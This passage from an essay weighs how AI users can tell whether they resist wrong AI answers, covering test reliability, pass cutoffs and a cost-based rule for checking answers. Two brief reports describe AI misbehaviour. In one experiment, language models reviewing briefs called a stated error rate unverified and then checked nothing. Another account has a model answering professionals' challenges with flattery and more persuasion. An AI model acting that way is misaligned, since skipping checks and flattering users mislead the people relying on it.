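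Other philosophers deny that someone who reasoned well has to lower her confidence. The pilot's gauge and the distance still support the same conclusion, and her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. On this view, if she lowers her confidence because of a mistake she might have made but didn't, she believes less than her evidence supports. Thomas Kelly defended a view of this kind about disagreements between equally able people, although he later softened it. But the view may require the pilot to believe both that there is enough fuel and that her reasons for thinking so are probably worthless. Sophie Horowitz argues that it is usually irrational to hold such a pair of beliefs.

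Maria Lasonen-Aarnio separates two questions that people in the debate tend to conflate: whether a belief fits the evidence, and whether the person manages her beliefs sensibly. A pilot who ignores a warning that she may be hypoxic may believe exactly what her gauge supports, but she is following a habit that could kill her when she really is hypoxic.

This distinction also applies to the AI user. Suppose she rejects a wrong answer for good reasons, even though she has read that people like her usually accept such answers. She may well be right to keep her view of that answer, but it doesn't follow that she knows she is resilient. She can't use the advice "keep your confidence if you reasoned well" as a test, because a user whom the AI has misled also thinks she reasoned well and will also keep her confidence.

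The pilot has a specific reason to doubt her judgment, but a user may not. The mere possibility of impairment can't be reason enough, since everyone has to trust their own judgment to some extent. How much a user should doubt herself depends on how often people like her accept wrong answers in that kind of task, just as how much the pilot should doubt herself depends on her altitude. The pilot can also respond to her doubt by landing at the nearer airport, but a user who loses confidence in her judgment may defer to the assistant, which makes her more likely to accept a wrong answer.

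## The case that only an outside test could tell

A pilot who suspects she is short of oxygen can clip a pulse oximeter to her finger. It estimates how much oxygen her blood is carrying, and the reading doesn't depend on how clear her head feels. Some people think AI users need something similar, because their behavior might show whether they resist wrong answers and introspection can't. A tester could run wrong-advice trials, in which a person answers a question, is deliberately given wrong AI advice, and then decides whether to keep her answer. The result wouldn't depend on her own opinion of how well she resists bad advice. She would still have to judge whether the test was any good, but other people could check that too.

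Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a neuroscientist who gets AI feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence, because her "mind is active". Requarth admits to using much the same test, asking himself "Does it feel like AI is influencing me?" rather than what evidence he has been tracking. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, as much as they swayed undergraduates, but the agents largely denied being influenced while the students admitted it.

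Because the researchers had set the prices themselves, they could detect an influence that the agents denied. But they detected it in the agents as a group, so any one agent could reply that she was an exception. Testing her claim would require a measure that works for individuals, which is much harder to build than an experiment that shows an average effect.

### Strong effects and poor rankings

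It seems natural to start from an experiment that works nearly every time and use it to compare people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, show why this often fails. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink color of a word and are slower when the word is the name of a different color. When several laboratories repeated this experiment as part of a larger project, every one of them found the effect. Hedge and colleagues gave seven well-established tasks of this sort to students twice, about three weeks apart, and checked whether the same students came out high and low both times. This is test-retest reliability, and they measured it with the intraclass correlation:

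Intraclass correlation = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

An intraclass correlation of 1 means that everyone got the same score both times, and 0 means that a person's first score does not predict the second. For the Stroop effect on reaction times, the correlation was 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. For the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow and ignore the arrows around it, it was 0.40 and 0.57. Another task measures how much faster people identify a large letter than the small letters that form it. That effect was about the same size in both sessions, but its intraclass correlation was zero.

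An experiment works best when everyone reacts alike, but ranking people is only possible if they differ. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, points out that whether a given amount of noise is large or small depends on how much people vary. If people's true reaction times differ by only a few milliseconds, 30 milliseconds of noise will hide the differences, but if they differ by 200 milliseconds, the same noise hardly matters. So an experiment in which wrong AI advice misleads most participants may be a poor way to rank them by resilience.

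The difference between two scores is often less reliable than the scores themselves. In the first group of students, reaction times on the two kinds of flanker trial had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them, which is the flanker effect, had a reliability of only 0.40. Measuring how far a person's accuracy falls after wrong advice also involves subtracting one score from another.

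Better design can help. *Calibration of cognitive tests* reports that modified versions of some of these tasks gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which drew on more than 250 people, found that reliability improves with more trials, though a stable estimate for one person may take more than one session.

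The closest evidence on advice comes from Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*. In Basel, 39 adults did the same task twice, two weeks apart. On each of 153 trials, they predicted which of two colors would win a lottery, using a pie chart of the odds and a video of a human adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. As a group, they rated the adviser as more helpful when the advice was better. But the intraclass correlation between sessions for how often a person followed the advice was below 0.5. A test of resilience to AI could be more reliable, since this was a small study of human advice and its measure counted following good and bad advice alike. It would need to be more reliable, because a test this unstable would often give the same person a different result two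 weeks later.

### The margin of error on one person's score

Reliability describes a test across many people. To find out what it implies for one person's score, testers use the standard error of measurement:

Standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

According to *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, a 95% interval for one person extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of her score. Suppose scores on a resilience test average 55% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a user scores 75%. If the test's reliability is 0.9, the standard error is about 6 points and her interval runs from 63% to 87%. If its reliability is 0.5, the standard error is 14 points and the interval runs from 47% to the top of the scale.

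Real tests can be this imprecise. The Implicit Association Test uses the speed at which people sort words and pictures to measure attitudes they may not report, and its scores run from −2 to 2. The same paper cites an estimate that a score of 0.30 has an interval from −0.51 to 1.11, so the person could lean either way. (That estimate used the test's validity in place of its reliability.)

The simple formula also misleads when reliability is low, according to *The Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test*, a study of norms for a memory test. Because of regression to the mean, the best estimate of a person's true level is closer to the average than their score is. At a reliability of 0.5, it is halfway between the two, or 65% for the user who scored 75%. The standard error of this estimate is the standard deviation times √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), or 10 points. Her interval becomes 45% to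 85%, so she may be less resilient than the average user even though she scored well above average.

### How many wrong-advice trials it takes

A tester can calculate how much a handful of trials shows about one person, even without data on other people. If a user resists wrong advice on 4 of 5 trials, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from roughly 28% to 99%. Someone who gives in to wrong advice most of the time could get 4 out of 5 by luck. Existing datasets often have this few trials. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, analyzes two datasets with only five wrong-advice trials per person. That is enough to study averages across hundreds of people, but Liu leaves the reliability of individual scores to future studies with more trials.

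Suppose the user wants evidence that she resists at least 90% of wrong advice. If her true rate were exactly 90%, her chance of resisting in all of n trials would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 29 trials (4.7%). She therefore needs 29 successes in a row to support "at least 90%" with one-sided 95% confidence. If she fails once, she needs 46 trials in total.

A test this strict would fail many people who deserve to pass. A user who resists 95% of wrong advice has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a mistake. A longer test that allowed a few mistakes would be fairer, but it would take more work to write and more time to complete.

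The test would be longer still if, as in relative self-reliance, a trial counts only when the person's first answer was right. If she is right on her own 60% of the time, she needs about 48 wrong-advice trials to get 29 that count. The tester also has to mix these with right advice, or the person will soon learn to reject everything. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, the test needs about 190 questions, which would take more than six hours at two minutes each. This is still far quicker than waiting for the assistant to make enough mistakes in daily use. But these figures hold only if all wrong answers are equally hard to catch, and her results on 29 crude errors would be poor evidence of how well she catches subtle ones.

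### Predicting what people do outside the test

A test can be reliable without measuring the right thing. Hedge and colleagues also gave their students a questionnaire about impulsivity, and its reliabilities, roughly 0.7 to 0.9, were higher than those of most of the tasks. The students described themselves consistently, which they could have done even if their descriptions were inaccurate.

A resilience test therefore needs criterion validity, which here means that its scores predict how people respond to wrong AI answers in ordinary use. People taking a test know that some of the advice may be bad, and they have little to do but look for it. At work, they may have a deadline and no reason to expect an error that day. To check whether scores predict behavior at work, researchers could test people and then, with their consent, place known errors in their AI assistants' answers over the following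 weeks. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of measures of competent AI use, Verí (2026) suggests judging placement tests by samples of people's completed work after thirty and sixty days, for instance by counting unsupported claims.

Unreliable measures make criterion validity harder to show. The expected observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In an example from Hedge and colleagues, the true correlation is 0.7 and both measures have a reliability of 0.6, so the expected correlation is only 0.42, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in behavior. The criterion is unreliable too, because a few weeks of work may contain only a handful of planted errors per person.

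### What a pass would be worth

A test needs a cutoff score for resilience, and that score has to correspond to a level of resistance that is good enough for the purpose. Scoring higher than most people doesn't make someone resilient, because most people may be exposed. Verí's review found no validated cutoffs for the workplace.

Even a fairly accurate test can pass many exposed users. Suppose that 30% of users are resilient and that a test has 80% sensitivity, meaning that 80% of resilient users pass, and 80% specificity, meaning that 80% of exposed users fail. (This kind of sensitivity has nothing to do with the metacognitive sensitivity of a person's confidence.) Out of 1,000 users:

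| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **300 resilient users** | 240 | 60 |
| **700 exposed users** | 140 | 560 |

Of the 380 people who pass, 140 are exposed, or about 37%. The test is wrong about only one person in five, but exposed users so outnumber protected ones that many of the passes are false. Failing is more informative, since about 90% of those who fail are exposed.

A stricter cutoff makes a pass more trustworthy but fails more resilient users. If it lowered sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 95%, 180 resilient and 35 exposed users would pass, so only 16% of those who passed would be exposed. But 120 resilient users would fail instead of 60. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital choosing who may approve AI-drafted prescriptions should worry more about false passes than a company choosing who may use AI to draft its newsletter.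 Retakes weaken any cutoff. An exposed user with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, if the attempts are independent.

The chance that someone who passes is resilient also depends on how common resilience is in their group. With the original 80% figures, if 60% of a group is resilient, as might be true of experienced specialists, 86% of those who pass are resilient. If only 10% of the group is resilient, 31% of those who pass are. To interpret her result, a user who passes needs to know the rate among people like her, which nobody can work out from her answers.

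Testers could instead report a probability, such as an 80% chance of resisting the next wrong answer in a certain kind of task. These probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the people given an 80% chance do resist. Checking this takes many people. If 80 out of 100 resist, the true rate for people with that score could still be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, and researchers would need another hundred or so people for each additional score. Calibration also isn't enough, because a test that gave everyone the average figure would be calibrated.

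### New tasks and newer models

All this work would establish what a score means for only one kind of task and one generation of AI. Verí warns that measurement properties don't automatically carry over between groups, so norms from German-speaking adults can't serve as a workplace cutoff in another country without local evidence. Scores may not carry over between tasks either, since the nurse who resists overreliance on AI for drug doses is still vulnerable to it when she asks about her pension.

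Verí also notes that test questions about AI become outdated quickly because their difficulty changes as products change. A test might include invented court citations like those that embarrassed lawyers a few years ago. Many users now know to look for those, so they could pass and still miss a newer model's subtler mistakes. If researchers follow several hundred people for months to validate a test's predictions, the company may have replaced the model before they finish.

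Verí recommends relying on durable principles where possible and regularly reviewing questions that depend on a particular tool. Testers could also collect wrong answers from each new model and repeat the validation with a smaller sample. A result should include the date and the name of the system, and a user should trust it less as time passes and the system becomes outdated.

### If resilience depends on the situation

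Resilience to overreliance may not be a lasting quality that a test could find. The same person may accept a wrong tax figure late on a Friday and catch it on Monday morning. Liu holds that resilience depends on the task, the way the AI fails and the period of observation, and is not a stable personality characteristic. If Liu is right, certifying someone as resilient in general would make no sense.

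The evidence is mixed. Karvelis and colleagues found that measurement noise explained only part of the instability in people's advice-taking. They suspect that mood, motivation and energy explain much of the rest, but they hadn't recorded these. In most of Hedge and colleagues' tasks, however, people's scores were inconsistent even within a single session, so changes over the three weeks were probably not the main problem. Hedge and colleagues concluded that the students differed too little from one another for these tasks to tell them apart.

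There is some evidence that people differ in how they work with AI, beyond differences in what they know. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann, who found that a person's ability to solve problems with an AI was statistically distinct from their ability to solve them alone. But working well with an AI includes using its correct advice, and the finding doesn't establish that someone who works well with an AI would also resist its wrong advice, or work well with it on a different task.

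If resilience does depend mainly on the situation, a test could still support narrower claims. A tester might report that a nurse resisted 45 of 50 wrong answers about drug doses from a particular assistant in a particular month, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. This result would be useful to her ward, even if nobody could use it to predict how she would respond to wrong answers about her pension.

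Organizations could also test situations instead of people. Liu proposes exposing different interfaces to the same AI failures and comparing how well users perform, while checking that they still benefit when the advice is right. These comparisons don't require an accurate score for each person, but the measurements must still be reasonably reliable. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability also makes differences between groups look smaller, which would affect a comparison of doctors with nurses, for example.

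The averages would help individuals too. A user wants to know whether she would resist a wrong answer, not how she compares with her colleagues. Suppose that in some kind of task everyone would truly resist between 35% and 45% of wrong answers. A test would rank these people badly because they are so similar, but their similarity would also make the group average a good estimate for each of them. A member of the group could learn, without taking the test herself, that she would probably accept most wrong answers.

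## The case for acting as if exposed

Most users have never been tested for overreliance and don't know how often people like them accept wrong answers, but they still have to decide what to do with the answers they get. The precautionary argument is that they should check them. Many people are exposed to overreliance, a user can't rule out that she is one of them, and the effort of checking is usually small compared with the harm from an error she misses. So she should check by default until she has evidence that she would notice errors without checking.

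### Where the argument comes from

Several writers supply parts of this argument, but no single work seems to make all of it, though Requarth comes closest. He thinks existing studies create a strong presumption that people miss AI's influence on them. He compares asking yourself whether AI is influencing you to asking a friend who has had four beers whether he is OK to drive. He puts the burden of proof on any group that claims to be an exception, even if some scientists are more resistant than most people.

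*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* applies similar reasoning to people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Many more people have fooled themselves this way than have made real breakthroughs, so the post urges readers to test their idea even if they feel sure of it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence overreliance* goes further, saying that treating a language model's output as correct without appropriate checks is itself a vulnerability, whoever does it.

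The premise that people can't simply correct this on their own comes from epistemology. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues that people know humans are prone to bias but overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should take advice and use reasoning aids but not why they should do so themselves. He concludes that it is sometimes right to interfere with a person's inquiry without her consent, for the sake of her own knowledge. The precautionary argument is milder because it asks users to adopt the rule themselves. But it still relies on users seeing why they need the rule, and Ahlstrom-Vij expects that they won't.

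### When a check pays

The claim that checks are cheap compared with errors can be put as a rule. A user should check when

p × q × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that she is exposed, q is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, L is the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, d is the share of that loss that a check would prevent, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose an assistant tells a user that her insurance will pay for a $2,000 dental treatment, and such answers are wrong 5% of the time. Reading the policy takes her ten minutes, which she values at $10, and averts 60% of the loss on average, because she might misread it. If she is certain to be exposed, reading it saves her 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60 on average. If she is exposed with probability p, it saves her p × $60, so reading the policy is worth the time unless p is below about 0.17.

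A one in five chance of exposure is therefore enough for the argument to hold, even though it started from the stronger premise that exposure is common. A user who is 80% sure that she would notice a wrong answer should still read the policy.

If only $20 were at stake, the $10 check would save at most 60 cents, so it would never be worthwhile. For a user who is certain to be exposed, the check breaks even when the possible loss is $333. Acting as if exposed means setting p to 1, so in this example she would check only the answers that could cost her more than $333.

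Setting p too high also costs less than setting it too low. A resilient user who checks unnecessarily wastes $10 each time. An exposed user who skips the check loses $50 on average when $2,000 is at stake, and $290 when $10,000 is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) finds a similar asymmetry in a model of how long workers should spend checking AI drafts. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, and errors are common enough to be worth looking for, a worker who overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who underestimates it tenfold loses about seven. The model is about trust in the AI rather than in oneself, but too much of either leads to too little checking.

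For simplicity, the rule assumes that exposed users accept every wrong answer and resilient users accept none. Suppose instead that exposed users accept 80% of wrong answers and resilient users accept 10%. A user who is 90% sure she is resilient then has a 17% chance of accepting a wrong answer (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), which is just enough to make the check worthwhile.

She should also estimate p and q for the kind of question she is asking. Suppose half her questions are on familiar subjects, where p is 0.1 and q is 0.02, and half are on unfamiliar ones, where p is 0.9 and q is 0.08. Multiplying the average p by the average q gives a 2.5% chance that she will accept a wrong answer, but the true figure is 3.7%, because she is most exposed where the AI makes the most mistakes.

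### As AI errors become rarer

If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, reading the insurance policy saves at most $12 and is worthwhile only if p is above 0.83. The table shows how large the possible loss must be for a $10 check to be worthwhile, if the check still prevents 60% of that loss.

| AI's error rate | User certain to be exposed | User with a 50% chance of being exposed |
|---|---|---|
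| **5%** | $333 | $667 |
| **1%** | $1,667 | $3,333 |
| **0.1%** | $16,667 | $33,333 |

So better AI is a good reason to check less, even for someone who knows she is exposed. But people also give better systems more important work. If errors become ten times rarer and the typical loss from each one becomes ten times larger, checking is as worthwhile as before. The remaining errors may also be harder to find, which would lower d.

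In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the AI's error rate checks less as the AI improves, so she finishes sooner but the same share of her work contains an error. This continues until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo when missed, that happens at an error rate of about 0.85%.

A user can't assume that her assistant has reached that point, and showing that it has takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that she would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

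Occasional checks may be useful even when they rarely find anything. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm the steps an AI agent takes. It suggests that as the agent's errors become rarer, checks matter less for catching mistakes and more for keeping users from becoming complacent. The rule above omits this benefit because it counts only the answer at hand. The paper also proposes studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems.

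### What a test of exposure would be worth

A test that gave a user a better estimate of p could spare her unnecessary checks, but it is worth taking only if the result could change what she does. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) found that AI models often ignore this principle. In one scenario, six of the seven models tested a collaborator's reliability, even though the test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

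In the earlier example, 70% of users are exposed, and 80% of resilient users pass the test while 80% of exposed users fail it. Without a test result, the user with the insurance question should read the policy, since doing so saves 0.7 × $60 = $42 on average. If she fails the test, she should still read it. If she passes, she still has a 37% chance of being exposed, so reading the policy saves $22 on average, which is $10 more than it costs. The test is worthless to her because she should read the policy whatever the result.

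The stricter version of that test, which only 5% of exposed users pass, is hardly better. A user who passes has a 16% chance of being exposed, so she can stop checking, but this saves her only 23 cents per question. Since about a fifth of users pass, the test is worth 5 cents per question to someone who hasn't taken it yet. A perfect test would be worth $3, because 30% of users would learn that they can skip the $10 check.

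Tests are worth more when the decision is close. If the treatment cost $600 instead of $2,000, the user should still check before taking the test, but she could stop checking if she passed even the original version, which would then be worth about $1.28 per question.

### Checking is different from rejecting

Some people respond to the risk by avoiding AI altogether. *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* recommends that readers minimize their direct use of chatbots, because chatbots may be able to induce psychosis in an unknown percentage of users. One commenter replied that chatbots are too useful to give up. Psychosis is much worse than a wrong answer, and avoidance may be sensible for someone at risk of it. For people concerned only about ordinary errors, the protection is usually not worth losing the benefits of AI.

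Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on her own and the AI is right 95% of the time. If she ignores its advice, she makes 30 mistakes in 100 questions instead of 5. At $2,000 per mistake, the extra mistakes cost her an average of $500 per question, or 50 times the price of a check. If she checks every answer and catches 60% of the errors, she makes 2 mistakes, as long as the checks don't lead her to reject right answers.

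*PA-User* (2026) simulates how people deal with AI-generated content and treats accepting, verifying and discarding an item as separate choices. Its simulated users choose based on how much they trust the source, how much is at stake and how much effort they have left. It sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations. If nothing is at stake, the users accept everything.

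Research on simple statistical formulas also shows the danger of rejecting good advice. A doctor can use such a formula to diagnose a patient from a few symptoms and test results. According to a review quoted in *Esoteric Reliabilism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2019), the formulas did as well as or better than experts' judgment in virtually all of nearly 100 studies. Experts who override the formulas tend to do worse. People see far more exceptions to a formula than there are. In a well-known example of a real exception, a formula predicts how often a man goes to the movies, and anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore it.

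Experts who do worse than one of these formulas have usually replaced it with their intuition. So although an accurate AI resembles such a formula, the experts' results are a weak argument against checking its answers. The user who opens her insurance policy gets new information. She should override the assistant if the policy contradicts it, but not merely because the answer feels wrong.

People can have reasons to work without AI that have nothing to do with accuracy. *The Special Value of Epistemic Self‐Reliance* (2013) argues that some intellectual achievements require a person to rely on herself, and that doing so can be worthwhile even if it is a less reliable way to reach the truth. A student who wants to understand a proof may be right to work it out alone, although she is more likely to make a mistake.

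### Rules fixed in advance

A user who decides case by case whether to check an answer has to judge whether it looks doubtful, and exposed users do this badly. She would do better with a rule based on things she can easily see, such as how much money is involved and whether she can undo the decision. The Gradient Institute's *Guide to using AI safely* (2026) takes this approach, advising beginners to start with low-consequence tasks whose results are easy to verify and undo.

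By contrast, Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, ask users to sort tasks by how much they know. A user who knows enough to do a task alone can delegate it to the AI and check the output. If she has some knowledge but not enough, the AI can help her learn. Sorting tasks this way may help users decide what to learn, but it does little to protect someone who overestimates her knowledge, because she will put tasks in the wrong category.

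The advice article *Judge first, then ask* recommends that users answer a question themselves before consulting the AI, rather than rely on double-checking. The user then has a view that the AI hasn't influenced and can see whether she changes it. This matters because, as Requarth points out, a person can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still come away thinking about different questions than she started with. But answering first doesn't help someone with no view of her own, like the applicant who asked about a deadline.

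The applicant instead needed a rule to consult an independent source whenever more than a set amount was at stake. Questioning the assistant again doesn't count. An MIT Sloan article describes professionals who challenged a language model's conclusions and got more persuasion in return, including flattery and more data supporting its original answer. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* suggests asking a different model with no memory of the earlier conversation, and deciding how much weight to give its verdict before reading it. It also warns against taking any criticism back to the first model, which may explain it away. But a second model is only partly independent because it may share the first one's mistakes, so the official notice would have been a better source.

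It also helps to decide, before seeing the AI's answer, whether to look something up. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyzes a model in which people can gather more information after getting AI advice, and the advice affects how much they gather. In some cases they make worse decisions than they would have without the advice. For example, the applicant might have opened the notice if she hadn't had an assistant to ask.

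Sticking to the rule is difficult. Ahlstrom-Vij cites research by Sieck and Arkes, who found that people abandon reliable rules because they are overconfident that they can do better by choosing when to follow them. He also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats that always choose green are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green 75% of the time and red 25%, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are otherwise random.

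Ahlstrom-Vij therefore thinks most people should treat reliable rules as things one simply does, because someone who sees a rule as a means to accuracy will keep finding reasons to make exceptions. A user who calculates p × q × d × L for every answer would have this problem, since she could always talk herself into a lower p. Instead, she could calculate it once, set a limit of, say, $350, and not reconsider it during a conversation.

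Even a firm commitment can fail. *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* gives the example of its author's grandparents, who announced publicly that they wouldn't buy a timeshare, then bought one after several hours with a salesman. A rule is safer if someone else enforces it, such as a colleague who won't approve a payment until she has seen the invoice.

### The comparison with drunk driving

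Most countries limit how much alcohol a driver may have in her blood, and a driver over the limit breaks the law even if she feels fine. Alcohol can impair her sense of how drunk she is, so the law doesn't rely on her opinion. It also makes no exception for an experienced driver who might drive better over the limit than a sober beginner. The precautionary argument is that AI users should likewise act as if they are exposed to overreliance, even if they are experienced or feel protected.

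Users have no equivalent of a breath test to measure their exposure to overreliance, so a rule for AI use has to depend on the stakes instead. That makes it more like a seat belt law than a drunk-driving law. People wear seat belts on every trip because they can't tell which trip will end in a crash.

Drunk drivers also endanger other people, whereas the applicant who missed her deadline mostly harmed herself. The comparison therefore supports compulsory checks more strongly for nurses and accountants than for private users. Forcing checks on someone purely for her own good is harder to justify. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* argues that anyone who interferes with another person's inquiry for that person's own good must be unusually well placed to know better, and that few people are. A user who adopts the rule for herself avoids this problem.

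### Objections

A user can trust her judgment in general, as Foley says everyone must, and still doubt this one skill. So the argument doesn't undermine itself by requiring her to trust her judgment when she adopts the rule. She can work out the rule slowly and ask other people to check it, and she doesn't need precise figures. In the insurance example, the advice is the same for any p between 0.17 and 1.

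The objection is stronger against the check itself. If she is likely to misread the policy, as the tenant misread her lease, reading it may prevent only 10% of the loss instead of 60%. Reading it then saves at most $10, so it breaks even only if she is certain to be exposed. She needs a check that doesn't depend on the skill she lacks, such as asking the insurer to confirm the coverage in writing.

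Another worry is that someone who keeps telling herself she can't spot wrong answers may lose confidence in judgments that have nothing to do with AI. She may also pass up good advice out of fear. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) cites a study in which people who were more anxious about AI had weaker motives for using it, with a correlation of −0.40.

However, the rule requires users to act, whether or not they feel doubt. Pilots go through a checklist before takeoff without concluding that they can't fly. Doubt may not even help, since warnings alone often fail to protect people, and Lijo's experiment shows that doubt doesn't always lead to checking. Language models reviewed financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. In one condition, the instructions included a stated error rate of 3% and a direction to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews,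 the models called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. People might behave differently.

A more political objection is that the stance shifts a duty from designers and employers to users. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* argues that the notice that an AI "may make mistakes" already does this. The notice makes errors sound exceptional and lets companies act as if users had taken responsibility for checking, even though the product makes checking unlikely. The burden is also unequal. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes how poor internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a lack of local reference works make checking harder in poorer places. If reading the policy cost $30 instead of $10, it would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.5, so people with the least access to good sources would have to accept more errors.

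This is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it isn't a reason for the user to skip the check. A pedestrian should look before crossing even though drivers have a duty to stop. Designers and employers also affect whether checking is worthwhile under the rule. If an assistant linked to the relevant clause and cut the cost of a check from $10 to $2, checking would be worthwhile for anyone with more than about a 3% chance of being exposed. An employer who expects staff to approve fifty AI drafts a day raises the cost of every check, since each one puts them further behind. L also has to include any loss to a client or patient, or the user will check too little.

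Finally, skilled users may object to paying for checks that mainly protect less skilled users. An expert who would catch nearly every error still spends $10 on each check, or $20,000 a year if she handles 2,000 high-stakes answers. Ahlstrom-Vij would exempt a few people from following rules blindly, because he thinks competent people judge themselves more accurately. But the evidence for this is disputed, and he doesn't say how to identify who should be exempt, a group in which overconfident users would naturally include themselves.

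Skilled people can't safely assume they are exempt either. Requarth describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it.

However, experts have the most to gain from a good test. If a test showed that the expert with 2,000 answers a year was resilient, she could save up to $20,000 a year. Someone with ten such answers a year would save at most $100, which is less than the value of the six hours the test might take.

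## Whether users notice when AI has misled them

Users who always noticed when an AI misled them wouldn't need checks. People can't report the times they didn't notice, but researchers can ask them how sure they are of an answer, or how well they think they did on a test, and compare their estimates with their actual accuracy.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model Step 3.5 Flash got nearly all of them wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, everyone answered the same six questions and could answer "I don't know". Some participants had access to the model's answers and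 others worked alone.

In a replication of the first experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the model and 3% of the time when they could ask it. The answers they gave instead of declining were usually wrong. In the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% right with the model.

The AI users would presumably have got about 27.5% right without the model, because Marcoccia and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random. So they lost at least two thirds of the right answers they would have given. This is clearly overreliance, because they would have done better using their own judgment. The other wrong answers are harder to classify, because someone who doesn't remember the turtle can't reject a wrong color from memory, and the experiments didn't record whether anyone looked it up.

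Only one of the five experiments asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Average confidence | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 29.6 | 28% |
| **With AI** | 75.9 | 10% |
| **Without AI, money at stake** | 37.7 | 33% |
| **With AI, money at stake** | 73.5 | 17% |

If we read these ratings as percentages, people working alone were well calibrated on average, while people using AI with no money at stake were overconfident by 66 points. The difference may be partly because more people without AI said "I don't know" and presumably gave low ratings when they did. But even if everyone who said this had rated their confidence at zero, the people without AI who did answer would have averaged only about 36.

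When money was at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Based on the experiment's figures, AI users lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions and people without AI lost about 8 cents, so both groups would have done better on average by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Money did make people somewhat more careful. In the next experiment, which reminded them of the payments before each question, AI users asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. That may be true, but the paid AI users still did much worse than people without AI, who got 27% right.

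In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically. With no money at stake, people who saw it declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% for people without AI. So the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI, which matters now that search engines show AI summaries users didn't request.

These participants were far more likely to follow wrong advice than the people who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues, who kept about 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. This may be because the hotel study made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. The film questions were also harder, so people had less knowledge to check the model's answers against.

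### Estimates of a whole test

Film details are an extreme case because the AI was almost never right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, used a task on which ChatGPT was right about two thirds of the time. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had worked on the same problems without AI in earlier research. But the participants who used ChatGPT estimated afterwards that they had solved 16.5 on average.

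A second study casts doubt on whether ChatGPT caused these inflated estimates. This time Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group and offered everyone a bonus for estimating accurately. The 245 people with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while the 207 without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points, so ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by about the same amount.

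The results are less reassuring when counted as mistakes instead of right answers. People working alone made 10.3 mistakes on average and thought they had made 6.4. People with ChatGPT made fewer, 6.7, but thought they had made 2.9. They were aware of a smaller share of their mistakes, about 43% compared with 62% for people working alone.

Participants in the first study also estimated how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve by itself. Their average guess was nearly 18, although a few impossible answers above 20 seem to have raised it. ChatGPT solved 13.65 on average over 100 runs. Participants were right that they had done slightly worse than ChatGPT, so much of their error may have been about the AI and not about themselves.

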